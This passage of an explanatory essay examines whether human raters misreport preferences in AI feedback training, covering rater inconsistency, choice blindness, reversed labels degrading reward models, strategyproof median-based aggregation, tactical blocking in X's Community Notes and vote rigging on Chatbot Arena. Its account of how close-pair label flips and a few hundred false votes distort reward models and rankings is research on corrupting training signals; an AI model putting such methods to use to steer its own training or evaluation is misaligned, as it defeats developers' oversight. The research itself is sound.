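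In the first experiment, the figures on the screen influenced raters' choices even though nobody told the raters to use them. In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and the other raters answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

A reworded question can also fail to have the intended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that dropped the vehicle at a random exit, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted raters to consider where the vehicle had ended up as well as the points it had earned. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it did move raters towards judging decisions.

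Most of these groups were very small. The tests also count each comparison as separate evidence, even though one person could make 50, so a few unusual raters could have produced some of the differences. Raters who followed the intended measure did not always produce a better model. The group that learned to count points did so more faithfully than the control group, but the algorithm generally learned less about what to value in the game from that group's choices.

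These experiments changed how raters turned the goal of the game into a choice, but not the goal itself or what raters were told about how their ratings would be used. They are therefore good evidence that people can answer honestly and still give different answers when they understand the question differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to matter most for tasks with many steps, because the different measures largely coincide when raters compare single answers. For example, a rater comparing two records of an AI repairing a program could favour the one that has passed more tests so far or the one with the sounder approach.

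*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts and to say which parts of their own background had shaped each judgment. The exercise encouraged workers to deliberate more slowly and led some to reconsider their views. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how the same people would have rated the texts without the exercise.

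### The comparison that seems to be missing

None of this settles whether raters choose differently when they know a model will learn from their choices. Nobody seems to have published a randomised comparison of informed and uninformed raters of chatbot answers. Companies could easily run one with their own raters, and some may have done so privately.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that annotators "often adjust their preferences or annotations" when they believe their responses will shape a learning system. But they cite the bargaining experiments, in which people turned down low offers and did not compare chatbot answers. Recchia and colleagues came a little closer to testing this claim for language models, because they told participants that an AI would be conditioned to imitate them. However, their groups also differed in whether they saw arguments for both answers and in what they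 were told about a bonus, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about the imitation.

A useful test would have three groups of raters. One would receive only the rating criteria, another would also learn that a model will be trained on their ratings, and the last would also learn exactly how those ratings count. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of knowing about the training, and comparing the last two would show the effect of knowing the counting rule. The test should include some pairs in which one answer is clearly better, to see whether raters become more accurate, and some on which people's values conflict, to see whether they become more partisan.

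### Small shifts among unstable answers

The test would also have to be large, because honest raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side in only 68% of the repeated comparisons, and coin-tossing would have given 50%. Suppose each rater has a settled preference but picks the wrong answer by mistake at some rate *e*, independently each time. She chooses the same side twice if she is right both times or wrong both times:

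$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.68 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 0.2$$

In this simple model, one answer in five is a slip. Suppose uninformed raters really prefer the cautious answer in 60% of comparisons, and knowing about the training raises this to 65%. Because of the slips, the company records 56% and 59%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 1,500 comparisons per group without slips and about 4,300 with them. She would need still more if each rater supplied many of the comparisons.

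A deliberate shift can change which answer leads, while slips only pull the recorded share towards 50%, which weakens the apparent preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues found large inconsistencies in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, PluriHarms, a rater scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 for harm, although only the wording differed. These cases are extreme, and the same rater's scores for near-identical PRISM items differed by less than 15 points in 80% of pairs.

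A company might respond by removing inconsistent raters, but this can change the standard it is trying to measure. In PluriHarms, removing them reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as unstable raters tending to be more permissive, but part of the difference may come from the scale, because a rater who puts nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. For the same reason, a consistency check is unlikely to catch a rater who always rewards caution to make the model more cautious, and she might be the most consistent rater on the project.

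Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal unreliable ratings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested 50 online participants for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers. In four of each participant's comparisons, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the chosen one and asked the participant to justify it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

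This doesn't mean that 91% of preference ratings are meaningless. Participants made their original choices in the ordinary way, but the justification page didn't show the two answers side by side, so they could have chosen a paragraph for a good reason and then forgotten which one it was. Some also seem to have noticed more than they reported at the time, since 40% showed some form of awareness. But participants' reasons for the swapped answers were as long as their reasons for answers they had actually chosen, and took about as long to write. If honest raters can readily defend answers they rejected, a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a rater's choice reflected her real preference.

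Wu also reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons and trained reward models on the altered data. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. But the average gap between the models' scores for better and worse answers shrank steadily as more labels were reversed. In the smaller of two models, the gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, compared with about 33% in the larger.

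When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the scores were closest, the smaller model's preferences flipped in 40% of cases, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the clearest difference. Wu did not study strategic raters, but such a rater would be safest misreporting her preferences on close pairs, because nobody could confidently call her choice a mistake. Corrupting 30% of a dataset would still take many such raters.

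### How exaggeration pays

The median resists exaggeration better than the mean when each rater wants the result to be close to her own number. Suppose a company asks three raters how cautious its chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and they want 4, 5 and 9.

| What the raters report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 9 (all honest) | 6.0 | 5 |
| 0, 5, 9 (the first exaggerates) | 4.7 | 5 |
| 4, 5, 10 (the last exaggerates) | 6.3 | 5 |
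| 0, 5, 10 (both exaggerate) | 5.0 | 5 |

If the company uses the mean, the first rater can bring the setting from 6 down to 4.7, much closer to the 4 she wants, and the last rater can push it up a little. If the company uses the median, neither can gain. The first rater could move the median only by reporting a number above 5, and the last only by reporting one below 5, so each would move it away from the setting they want. The middle rater already has the setting she wants.

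The median achieves this by ignoring how far the outer raters are from the middle. The last rater could want a setting of 6 or 10, and the result would be the same. This removes the reward for exaggerating, but it also gives a rater with a strong, honest opinion no more influence than one with a mild opinion on the same side.

A rater who only chooses between two answers can still exaggerate a preference by picking one kind of answer more often than she honestly would. Suppose she slightly prefers cautious answers and would honestly pick the cautious one in 60 of 100 similar pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a score gap of 0.41. If she picks it in 95 pairs instead, the gap becomes 2.94, which overstates her preference by a factor of about seven.

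A rater can also lie about answers she doesn't care for. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and three colleagues, credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with observing that standard RLHF in effect pools preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer.

Suppose three raters compare every pair among four answers. Two of them rank the blunt answer first, the cautious one second, a rambling one third, and an off-topic one last. The third rater prefers the cautious answer to the blunt one but otherwise agrees. She pretends that the blunt answer is the worst.

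| Answer | Comparisons won when all are honest | Comparisons won after the third rater's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8 | 6 |
| Cautious | 7 | 7 |
| Rambling | 3 | 4 |
| Off the topic | 0 | 1 |

When every rater compares every pair, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by the number of comparisons they win, so the third rater's lie puts the cautious answer first. She lied only when she compared the blunt answer with two bad ones, and was truthful when she compared it with the cautious one. This is why the reasoning about honest votes on planting trees doesn't carry over to preference comparisons.

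In a real project, the third rater might never see those pairs, since raters do not normally choose what to compare. Her lie is also crude, and a supervisor who saw that she had preferred an off-topic answer to a good one would probably ask why.

### What it costs to prevent exaggeration

Kleine Buening and colleagues worked out how much a single rater could gain by misreporting her preferences and what would be lost by preventing this. In their model, each rater gives a weight to every known feature of an answer, such as how direct or reassuring it is, and the answer's value to her is the weighted sum of its features. She receives a fixed set of pairs of answers and chooses one from each pair according to the Bradley–Terry formula. She cares about how the finished model behaves, and the developer wants the behaviour with the highest average value across all raters. She misreports when she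 chooses as if she had different weights.

The simplest example has two raters and two answers. Answer A scores 0.5 for directness and 0.5 for reassurance, while answer B scores 0.75 for directness and 0 for reassurance. The first rater values only directness, and the second values only reassurance. However, the first rater pretends to dislike reassurance as much as she likes directness.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
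|---|---|---|
| True value to the first rater | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second rater | 0.50 | 0 |
| True total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value the first rater claims | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total the developer sees | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The developer chooses B, so the first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.50. A method designed to protect whichever rater is worst off can fail in the same way, because the first rater can pretend that answer A leaves her worst off.

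In the worst case, one rater can destroy almost all of the value. Suppose ten raters each get 1 point from answer A, and the method lets each rater report a preference worth at most a little over 10 points. An eleventh rater gets a tiny benefit from answer B. If she reports the maximum preference for B, the developer will choose B and the other ten will get nothing. The example requires everyone else's preferences to be small compared with the maximum one rater can report, so it is little guide to how much value a typical rater could destroy.

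Fully preventing strategic rating can lead to much worse results for the raters as a group. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting to show that a strategyproof method must in general either follow one fixed rater or only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose ten raters would all get nearly 1 point from one answer, but the fixed rater slightly prefers another that is worth almost nothing to everyone else. Following her gives a total of about 1 point instead of nearly 10. With *k* raters, the worst case is therefore *k* times worse than the best available result. Kleine Buening and colleagues write in their abstract that any strategyproof algorithm "must perform k-times worse", but this refers to the worst case. If the raters want similar things, following one of them does little harm.

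To escape this result, the researchers assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour without affecting the others. They then propose a method built on the median:

1. Fit a separate set of weights for each rater from her own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Value each possible way for the model to behave at the lowest figure that fits the margins of error, and choose the behaviour with the highest of these cautious values.

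Suppose three raters give caution the weights −1, 2 and 3. The total is 4, so a developer who adds up the weights will make the model cautious. If the first rater claims a weight of −6, the total becomes −1 and the developer will do the opposite. The median is 2 in both cases. To change the median, the first rater would have to claim to like caution more than she does, which could only hurt her. Because the developer can set caution without changing any other feature, she can't gain by misreporting her other weights either.

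In real answers, these qualities tend to vary together. An answer that gives more detail is usually longer, and one that adds warnings is usually less direct. The method also estimates each rater's weights from a limited number of comparisons, and when a weight is near zero, an estimation error can reverse the apparent direction of the preference. Raters can therefore still gain slightly by misreporting. The guaranteed limit on that gain halves when each rater judges four times as many pairs.

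The method also needs many comparisons because it must estimate every rater's weights. One term in the guarantee grows with the number of raters and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each one supplies. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must judge four times as many pairs to keep that term the same, so the project needs eight times as many comparisons. The guarantee is an upper limit on the loss, and real performance could be better. The Command A evaluation used about 65 raters for 800 pairs. If one person judged each pair, that is about 12 pairs per rater, far too few to estimate anyone's weights on more than a handful of features.

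The proof that the method approaches the best possible behaviour as raters are added also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight. This holds when opinions are spread evenly around the middle, but not when they are lopsided. Suppose 70% of raters slightly dislike caution, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% badly need it, with a weight of 1. The average is 0.23, so a cautious model would give the raters more value overall. But the median remains −0.1 however many raters the company hires, so the method will make the model incautious.

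Other researchers have proposed payment schemes, some of which charge each rater for the losses her answers cause to others. In the example with two raters, lying would gain the first rater 0.25 but incur a fee of 0.50, so she would do better to be honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and it would be odd to charge workers for their opinions. Their own method is still theoretical. It needs weights on features that the developer already knows, and they leave more complicated reward functions to future work.

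### How likely raters are to steer a model

Strategic misreporting is probably rare among paid raters. Many have no strong opinion about how a company's chatbot should behave, and each has little influence. If a Command A rater changed all 12 of her comparisons from losses to wins for one model, she would raise that model's overall win rate by about 1.5 percentage points. She would also have to guess which answer came from which model. She could lose her job for blatant lies if the company compares her choices with its instructions.

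Such checks are weaker when honest people often disagree. Participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time, and the dataset's own researchers and raters had agreed 63% of the time, so a company can't treat every disagreement as suspicious. Checks may also teach raters to choose whatever the checker seems to want. This would reduce political steering, but the company would then be measuring its own opinion instead of the raters'.

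A rater who contributes little of the whole dataset can also contribute much of the data on one subject. Suppose a company collects 100,000 comparisons, of which only 50 concern the abortion law of a particular country. A rater who judges 20 of those 50 supplies 0.02% of the data but 40% of the direct evidence on that subject. She may well care about the subject, and she has far more influence over that part of the data than any participant in the Facebook experiment had over a news site.

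If the company's raters share a political outlook, their biases won't cancel out, and their agreement will look like a sign of quality. People who volunteer because of a cause are more likely to have both a strong view and a reason to act on it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the difference between volunteers and other raters as an open question. Paid raters can have a personal stake too. A translator who believes she is training her replacement might be tempted to mark down good translations. Researchers separately study data poisoning, in which an attacker supplies false ratings to damage a model.

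Raters seem more likely to change their answers out of a well-meant wish to teach the model than to lie strategically, because a strategic rater has to know roughly how her answers will count, while a well-meaning one only has to know that a model is learning from her. Strategyproof methods offer little protection against such teaching, because they limit what one rater can gain by misreporting her preferences but do not correct a change that most raters make together.

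Developers can still find where a few raters have too much influence without guessing anyone's motives. They can remove one rater's answers at a time, refit the reward model, and check which subjects its preferences change on. If removing one person's answers reverses the model's preference on a subject, the developers need more raters for that subject, whether or not that person answered honestly.

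## Public votes on fact-check notes and chatbots

X, formerly Twitter, publishes every rating in Community Notes, where users fact-check one another's posts, along with the code that turns those ratings into decisions. This lets outsiders check how much the decisions depend on a few raters, which most companies that train language models don't allow. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two AI answers is better, has released more than a million of its votes.

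The raters in both systems are volunteers who decide when to rate, and any of them can find out what a rating does. Unlike the Facebook experiment, neither live system has an uninformed control group, so their records don't show how the same people would rate if they thought their ratings had no effect.

### How a note reaches a post

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors must have used X for at least six months, with a verified phone number and no record of breaking its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). A contributor who finds a post misleading can write a short note to correct it, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X tells contributors on its help page that the public will see the note if enough people with different points of view find it helpful.

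At first, a note appeared if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, so one party's supporters could get a note displayed if they were the only people who rated it. This was a risk because contributors were partisan. *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022), cited in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), found that contributors tended to write notes on their political opponents' posts and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful.

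In 2022 Twitter replaced the rule with a model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, developed at the company. The model tries to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

$$\text{rating} = \text{overall level} + \text{rater's leniency} + \text{note's helpfulness} + (\text{rater's viewpoint} \times \text{note's viewpoint})$$

The overall level reflects how readily contributors in general call notes helpful, and leniency reflects how readily this rater does. The model uses no data on who supports which party. It finds the viewpoint numbers that best reproduce people's past ratings, and these numbers mostly separate two opposed camps. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater's and the note's viewpoints are on the same side of zero, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. A note appears in public only if its helpfulness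 term reaches 0.40.

The same favourable ratings could come from a helpful note or from a note that flatters its raters' views. The model attributes them to viewpoint wherever that explanation fits, because it penalises large numbers and does so five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03, each multiplied by the square of the number).

Suppose the overall level is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and raters have a viewpoint of 1 on the right and −1 on the left. Ten people on the right call a note helpful. To raise the prediction from 0.5 to 1, the note's helpfulness and viewpoint have to add up to about 0.5. The split with the lowest penalty is 0.08 for helpfulness and 0.42 for viewpoint, so the note stays hidden. If five people from each side call it helpful instead, any viewpoint number that raises the prediction for the right lowers it for the left, so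 the whole increase has to come from helpfulness.

| Who rated the note | Favourable ratings | 84% rule | Helpfulness term | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on the right, all in favour | 100% | Shown | 0.08 | Hidden |
| Nine on the right in favour, one on the left against | 90% | Shown | 0.00 | Hidden |
| Five on each side, all in favour | 100% | Shown | 0.49 | Shown |

Twitter's own surveys suggest that the change helped. People found the notes the new model selected more helpful than those simpler rules selected, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

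Ratings also affect the raters. Wojcik and colleagues describe a filter that drops raters if fewer than two-thirds of their early ratings match the outcome the model provisionally gives each note. Only ratings made before the outcome is public count, so nobody can pass the filter by copying. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) explains that new contributors can't write notes until they have earned enough "rating impact" by agreeing with eventual outcomes. Someone who wants to write notes therefore still has a reason to predict what other raters will say instead of judging whether the note is good.

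### Blocking a note from the other side

The model makes it hard for one party alone to get a note shown, but easier for the other party to block one. Suppose 90 people on the right and 10 on the left rate a note about a left-wing politician, and all think it is accurate. If they rate honestly, the note's helpfulness term is about 0.50 and the note is shown. If four of the ten on the left mark it "not helpful" to protect the politician, the term drops to about 0.30 and the note stays hidden, although 96% of raters still mark it helpful. If four of the 90 on the right marked it "not helpful" instead, the term would drop only to 0.48.

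A rater is therefore more likely to be pivotal when few others rating the note share their viewpoint. The rule isn't strategyproof in the way a median can be, since those four people got the result they wanted by misreporting.

A "not helpful" rating from the left could also have other causes. One rater may honestly find the note unfair, while another may be responding to an activist who asked thousands of followers to vote it down. All of these ratings look the same in X's data, so the model can't distinguish them. A rater who always votes with her party gets an extreme viewpoint number whether she does it from conviction or as a tactic.

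### When X changed the rule

One way to look for tactical rating is to see whether people rate differently once the tactic stops working. Bertani and colleagues compared English-language ratings from the eight months before the new model arrived on 28 February 2022 with those from the seven months after. At the time of the change, contributors saw a banner in the rating interface explaining that a note needed agreement between people who had sometimes disagreed in the past, and that majority rule didn't decide its status.

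Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps. The share of contributors below any given point on the viewpoint scale changed by at most 13 percentage points between the two periods, or by at most 9 points among people who rated in both. Bertani and colleagues also looked at pairs of people in which one had consistently praised or consistently criticised the other's notes. The share of these relationships that were critical rose from 32% to 39%, but the criticism followed party lines less closely.

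This fits the idea that some partisans had been voting tactically and gave up when their votes counted for less, but it is far from proof. The rule changed for everyone at once, and the number of people rating doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813. Russia had invaded Ukraine four days earlier, so contributors were probably rating notes on different subjects too. Limiting the analysis to people who rated in both periods doesn't fully remove the effect of the newcomers, because the model estimates each person's viewpoint relative to everyone else's ratings. The division also faded over months, which Bertani and colleagues interpret in one place as a sign of a more mixed group of contributors and in another as people adapting to the new incentives.

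They suggest that criticism rose because "not helpful" is the easier way to earn rating impact. One obvious flaw is enough to justify it, while rating a note "helpful" means checking that its sources support it. Contributors may also have noticed that, under the new rule, a "not helpful" from the right person can keep a note off the site, but this explanation predicts the same ratings as the first.

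It is uncertain whether the notes improved. Bertani and colleagues had outside evaluators judge 80 notes from each period, with ten evaluators per note. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

### Notes that never appear

Few notes win agreement across viewpoints. Chuai and colleagues report that X displayed 10.0% of 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and mid-2024 at some point, and that 30.2% of those later disappeared. That leaves 7% of the notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, ran X's published code on all 2.2 million notes up to December 2025, and 152,565 of them, also about 7%, qualified as helpful.

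The display rate is somewhat higher when counted by post instead of by note, because several people may write notes on the same post. Bertani and colleagues cite a figure of about 13% for the share that display a note among posts with at least one written. Those notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the number of reposts still to come keeps halving every six hours, 95% of all reposts have happened by 26 hours.

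Hiding a note can be the right outcome, since many notes are weak or wrong and the model is designed to filter them out. The number of accurate notes that stay hidden would be more informative. Nudo and colleagues cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which reported in 2024 that a large majority of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them.

The gaps are probably largest where people disagree most. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites researchers who think the model can't moderate the most polarised content, perhaps by design. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a note needs ratings from both sides to pass, which a small language community may never supply. That paper refits the model on 212.9 million ratings to allow for a second kind of disagreement, because people with the same politics can differ in how much they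 trust health agencies or official statistics. A model with only one viewpoint number might treat left-wing and right-wing vaccine sceptics as opposites and wrongly count their agreement on a note about vaccines as a sign of broad appeal.

Published notes attract more ratings, and more partisan ones. Chuai and colleagues found that once a note was visible, contributors whose past ratings resembled the author's became more supportive and those with opposite records became more negative. The negative ratings seem to account for many of the notes that later disappear. Publication also changes who does the rating, so this shift doesn't necessarily mean that people rate more tactically when there is a public note to defend or take down. Someone who never looks through unpublished notes may see a published one under a post by a politician she follows and sincerely dislike it.

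### The most active raters

Because X publishes its data and code, researchers can remove particular raters and see which decisions change. When Nudo and colleagues removed the ten most active of some 1.3 million raters, 4,587 notes lost their helpful status, or 3% of those that had it. When they removed the 10,000 most active, the old and new lists of notes rated unhelpful overlapped by only 69%. They describe 10,000 people as about 0.007% of raters, but they are nearly 0.8%.

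This result doesn't show that the ten contributors did anything wrong. The most active fifth of contributors supply about 80% of all ratings, and a system that relies on volunteers will always lose some decisions if it loses its busiest ones. Nudo and colleagues don't report the effect of removing the same number of ratings at random, so it is hard to know how much of the instability comes from who these people are and how much from notes being close to the threshold.

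They do find that the busiest raters are the most polarised, using a measure that combines which posts people choose with how they rate the notes on them. A rater who reads only notes on Democrats' posts and rates them all helpful gets the most Republican score possible, even if she would have found notes correcting Republicans just as helpful. A polarised score can therefore come from a partisan choice of posts even when every rating is sincere.

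Organised campaigns are easier to recognise because the organisers have to tell people what to do. The Tow Center, writing in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status. The Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals from that channel and one other.

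Even in this case, the note might have disappeared without the appeal, since three in ten displayed notes do at some point. The subscribers who answered the appeal were not necessarily lying, as many may have believed the claim about Kennedy and thought the note was wrong.

### How many votes separate two chatbots

Chatbot Arena's voters have no posts to defend, but some will favour a particular AI company. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that visitors write their own prompts and that the site hides the models' names to keep this bias out of the results. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, usually rescaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

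A small lead on this scale corresponds to a very small lead in votes. The last column below shows roughly how many direct votes between two models are needed for the expected lead to exceed the 95% margin of error, ignoring ties.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,600 |

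Each time one model's lead over another halves, the number of votes needed to tell them apart roughly quadruples. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used a public record of about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. Those models form 8,256 pairs, so the average pair has about 200 direct votes, enough to separate two models that are nearly 50 points apart. For closer models, the ranking relies on how each did against other models.

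An average model in that record took part in about 26,000 votes. If it had won half of them, 500 extra wins would raise its score by about 6 points, which could be enough to overtake a close rival. This is consistent with the vote-rigging study, in which researchers added false votes to a copy of the record. They found that a few hundred well-chosen votes could improve a model's rank, and the defences they tried did not fully prevent it. Because they used a copy to avoid contaminating the real leaderboard, their result shows how fragile the ranking was, but not whether anyone had exploited it.

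A company can also gain an advantage when all the votes are honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most in the period the paper covers.

A company can benefit from submitting several copies of the same model through luck alone. If it submits ten identical copies and each receives 3,000 votes, each score will typically be off by about 6 points, and the luckiest copy will on average score about 10 points too high. According to the table above, a rival would need thousands of direct votes to show that such a lead was not real.

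The gain grows when the versions differ. In simulations, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that testing ten versions raised the best score by around 100 points, enough to turn an even contest into one where the model wins 64% of votes. Presumably much of a gain that size comes from finding a version that voters do prefer. The researchers also entered several private versions of their own on the live site, and their scores benefited too. Every voter could be honest and unaware of the test. The distortion comes from the companies, which knew how the votes would be used and chose which results the public would see.

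### Telling taste from tactics

The best evidence that partisans sincerely differ in how they rate notes comes from people whose ratings had no consequences. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed ordinary Twitter users, who learned only at the end that the notes they had judged came from Birdwatch. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes chosen by the model at least somewhat helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. Since these users could not block a note or build a reputation through their ratings, a large partisan gap can exist without tactical rating. Contributors are a more committed group, and their gap may have additional causes, but partisan ratings in X's data are not in themselves evidence of dishonesty.

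False ratings by ordinary voters are much harder to find. Community Notes records show how people rated notes but not what they really thought of them, and among the ratings covered here, only those from before and after February 2022 show the same people under two rules. On Chatbot Arena, researchers would also have to know which model a voter believed she was rating. They can establish organised manipulation from evidence outside the votes, such as the Telegram appeals, or from the pattern of companies' submissions to the leaderboard. A campaign that left no such evidence would look like sincere disagreement among many voters.

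X could learn more by running an experiment with its banner. It could show a random half of new contributors an explanation of how their ratings decide which notes appear, show the other half an equally long message about something else, and give both groups the same notes to rate. If the informed contributors rejected more of the accurate notes about their own side's politicians than the others did, but both groups gave the same answers in a private survey about whether those notes were accurate, that would be good evidence of tactical rating.
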